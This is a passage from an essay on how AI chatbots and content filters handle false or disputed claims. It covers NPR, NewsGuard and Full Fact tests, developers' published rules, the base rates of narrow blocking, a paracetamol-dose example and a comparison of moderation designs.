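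For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the story about three quarters of the time, a very different result from a year earlier.

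Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, gives the counts for the worst failures. The chatbots did not challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. For the search engines, the relevant links on the first page offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. That comparison is important for premise 6, because someone whose answer a filter has blocked will often try a search engine next. (The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links.)

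Most of the chatbots' other imperfect answers mixed truth and error. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot added in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. Many readers would have stopped before then, so it matters where a caveat appears in an answer, as well as whether there is one.

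Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context. Microsoft's response was closer to blocking. NPR reports that Bing no longer produces an AI summary for the failed queries NPR shared with the company. This removes the false summaries but doesn't replace them with corrections.

The test was also in English, so it can't show how chatbots do in other languages. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed it. In NPR's test, ChatGPT answered a question about a petition against the president with a warning that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

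Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. Over five months from February, its staff asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing fact-checks of them, and recorded 39 major errors. Several models treated a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real. Grok misidentified a video of a fire near Glasgow's main station as one of an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv.

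Full Fact did not publish the total number of answers, so the 39 errors don't give an error rate. OpenAI and Google also complained that the charity had used developer channels rather than the ordinary apps, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Even without these objections, the difference from NPR's results makes sense, because Full Fact asked its questions before its own articles were online, and many of the questions were about pictures from that week's news, whereas NPR's stories had been circulating for longer. After the fact-checks appeared, the models corrected some of their answers, often citing Full Fact, but other answers stayed wrong. Grok corrected one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then denied that he was the mayor.

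A study by Morgan Wack and others, described by Abu-Fadel, fits this pattern. Models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of those that none had. A chatbot that answers with evidence depends on somebody having gathered it. People have usually gathered evidence on contested claims, often a lot of it, but none of these tests measured how fairly chatbots summarise it.

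Ordinary people seem to learn about politics at least as well from chatbots as from the usual alternative, searching the internet themselves (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

### What developers tell their models to do

The large developers already publish rules for how their chatbots should treat disputed facts, and none of the three below tells its chatbot to avoid them entirely.

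Under the version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules that NPR quotes, the assistant should focus on evidence from reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". Anthropic told NPR that it designed its chatbot, Claude, to point out when claims are disputed or sources conflict. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for balance where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and for plain statements where the evidence is clear. It also asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

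Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app come closest to a ban. Under them, Gemini should not produce factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Google's examples include medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus.

The rules could have led to different responses in the March 2020 dispute over airborne transmission. Under Anthropic's rule, a chatbot that found the evidence for aerosols suggestive should have said so and noted that the WHO disagreed. Under Google's, the response would have depended on whether the WHO's position counted as an established consensus. Under OpenAI's, the model would have had to work out which position had the strongest support, which was itself in dispute.

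These rules are for chatbots, and a separate filter doesn't have to follow them. A chatbot could give a careful, well-sourced answer about the origin of COVID-19 that meets all three companies' standards, but if the operator has installed a guard classifier with a "Misinformation/Conspiracy" category, the user might still see an apology instead.

### Blocking only a few kinds of claim

An operator can also limit blocking to claims about facts that a single official source settles, such as the date of an election, and to instructions that are likely to injure whoever follows them, like the advice about the gas leak.

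Official facts can be hard to state correctly because they change over time and differ from place to place. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports on ten weeks of daily tests that put 22 questions to leading chatbots, on subjects including voter ID and asylum support. No model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but models sometimes presented outdated rules as current or gave the rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. The ODI, a British institute that promotes open data, tested 11 models on questions drawn from the government's website and found that the quality of answers varied widely.

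A filter that relies on its memory will make the same mistakes. It should instead look up the official page for the user's area and run a groundedness check against that page. The operator then needs to claim very little authority, because the election office itself sets the election date.

Narrow blocking also eases the base-rate problem. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 500 contain a voting date and 25 of those dates are wrong. A checker catches 95% of the wrong dates and wrongly flags 1% of everything else it examines.

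| What the filter checks | Wrong dates caught | Wrongful flags | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 answers | 24 | about 1,000 | about 2% |
| Only the 500 with a voting date | 24 | about 5 | about 83% |

To pick out the 500, the filter only has to recognise a topic, which classifiers do fairly well. When the check fails, the operator can show the election office's date instead of an apology, so the user gets the right information even if the block was a mistake.

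### A disputed dose

Dangerous instructions are the harder group because the boundary can fall within a single subject. For example, Britain's National Health Service allows most adults up to 4 grams of the painkiller paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US) in 24 hours. The label of Extra Strength Tylenol, a leading American brand of the drug, sets the limit at 3 grams unless a doctor advises otherwise.

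A chatbot that gives 4 grams as the limit has followed one respectable source and contradicted another. A filter that blocks any dose above the lowest published limit will withhold standard British advice from British users. This may cause harm, because a patient in pain who gets no answer may guess the dose. A filter that blocks only doses above every recognised limit will allow both answers. It will still stop a chatbot from telling someone that the limits are just lawyers' caution and safe to ignore, which no health authority defends and which could destroy the person's liver.

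The looser rule seems better, but it has a cost. Four grams may be too much for someone who weighs very little or drinks heavily, and a filter that sees only the dose won't notice. The chatbot has to handle that by giving both limits and asking about the person's weight, drinking and other medicines. (As with the two people who described a bleed around the brain, the danger depends on the patient more than on whether the sentence is true.)

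The rule should also apply only to instructions, not to discussion. Suppose researchers test a dose above a drug's usual limit and report that it works better. The filter should allow an answer that describes the trial and mentions that doctors don't yet recommend the dose, because medical advice gets corrected through statements like this. It should stop an answer that tells the user to take the dose tonight. Classifiers will sometimes confuse the two, but the operator can at least write down the difference, and a reviewer can apply it without deciding whether the trial was right.

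### One claim under each design

Suppose a user asks where COVID-19 came from, and the chatbot's draft answer contains the sentence "The virus leaked from a laboratory." The table lists ordinary blocking first for comparison.

| Design | What the user sees | If there was no leak | If there was a leak | What the operator has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | An apology | The user doesn't read a false claim | The user loses a true claim | That the claim is false enough to hide |
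| Warning label | The sentence, marked "disputed" | Belief falls, perhaps by a quarter | Belief in a true claim falls | Which claims get a label |
| Middle category | An apology in strict mode, the bare sentence in loose mode | As with blocking, or no protection | As with blocking, or no loss | Whether doubtful content counts as unsafe |
| Answer with evidence | Both explanations, with experts' estimates and reasons | The user leans the right way but may still believe in a leak | The user knows that a leak is a serious possibility | How to summarise the evidence fairly |
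| Narrow blocking | The bare sentence | No protection | No loss | That the claim is neither an official fact nor a dangerous instruction |

The bare sentence is a bad answer even if it is true, because the evidence supports far less confidence. Only the fourth design fixes this, by replacing the sentence with both explanations and the probabilities that experts gave them in Ackerman and colleagues' survey. It is also the only design that needs a capable chatbot and good sources, and it costs more to run than a small classifier. Narrow blocking does nothing about the claim, but the operator can use it and still improve the answer.

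### Is a flag still a verdict?

Critics of moderation can object that these alternatives are less modest than they look. Labelling a claim "disputed" is itself a judgement, and readers treat it as a reason to disbelieve the claim. The BMJ's editors plainly saw "Missing Context" as an accusation, although Lead Stories had chosen its mildest rating.

Choosing which claims to flag also requires judgement. Suppose an operator labels "the virus leaked from a laboratory" as disputed but leaves "the virus came from a market" unlabelled. Each decision looks defensible on its own, but readers may conclude from the missing label that someone has confirmed the market claim, which is called the implied truth effect. An answer that presents evidence has a similar weakness, because someone or something chose which studies to mention and which to put first.

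The objection is right that a flag requires some authority, but a flag is not equivalent to a block, because a reader who sees the claim, the flag and a link can find out that the flag is wrong. The wording of the flag also matters. Labelling a claim "false" is a verdict on where the virus came from, which nobody can currently check. An operator could instead attach the same sentence to both the laboratory claim and the market claim: "Most experts surveyed in 2024 thought a natural origin more likely, but about one in five did not." That sentence describes the state of expert opinion, and anyone can check it against the survey.
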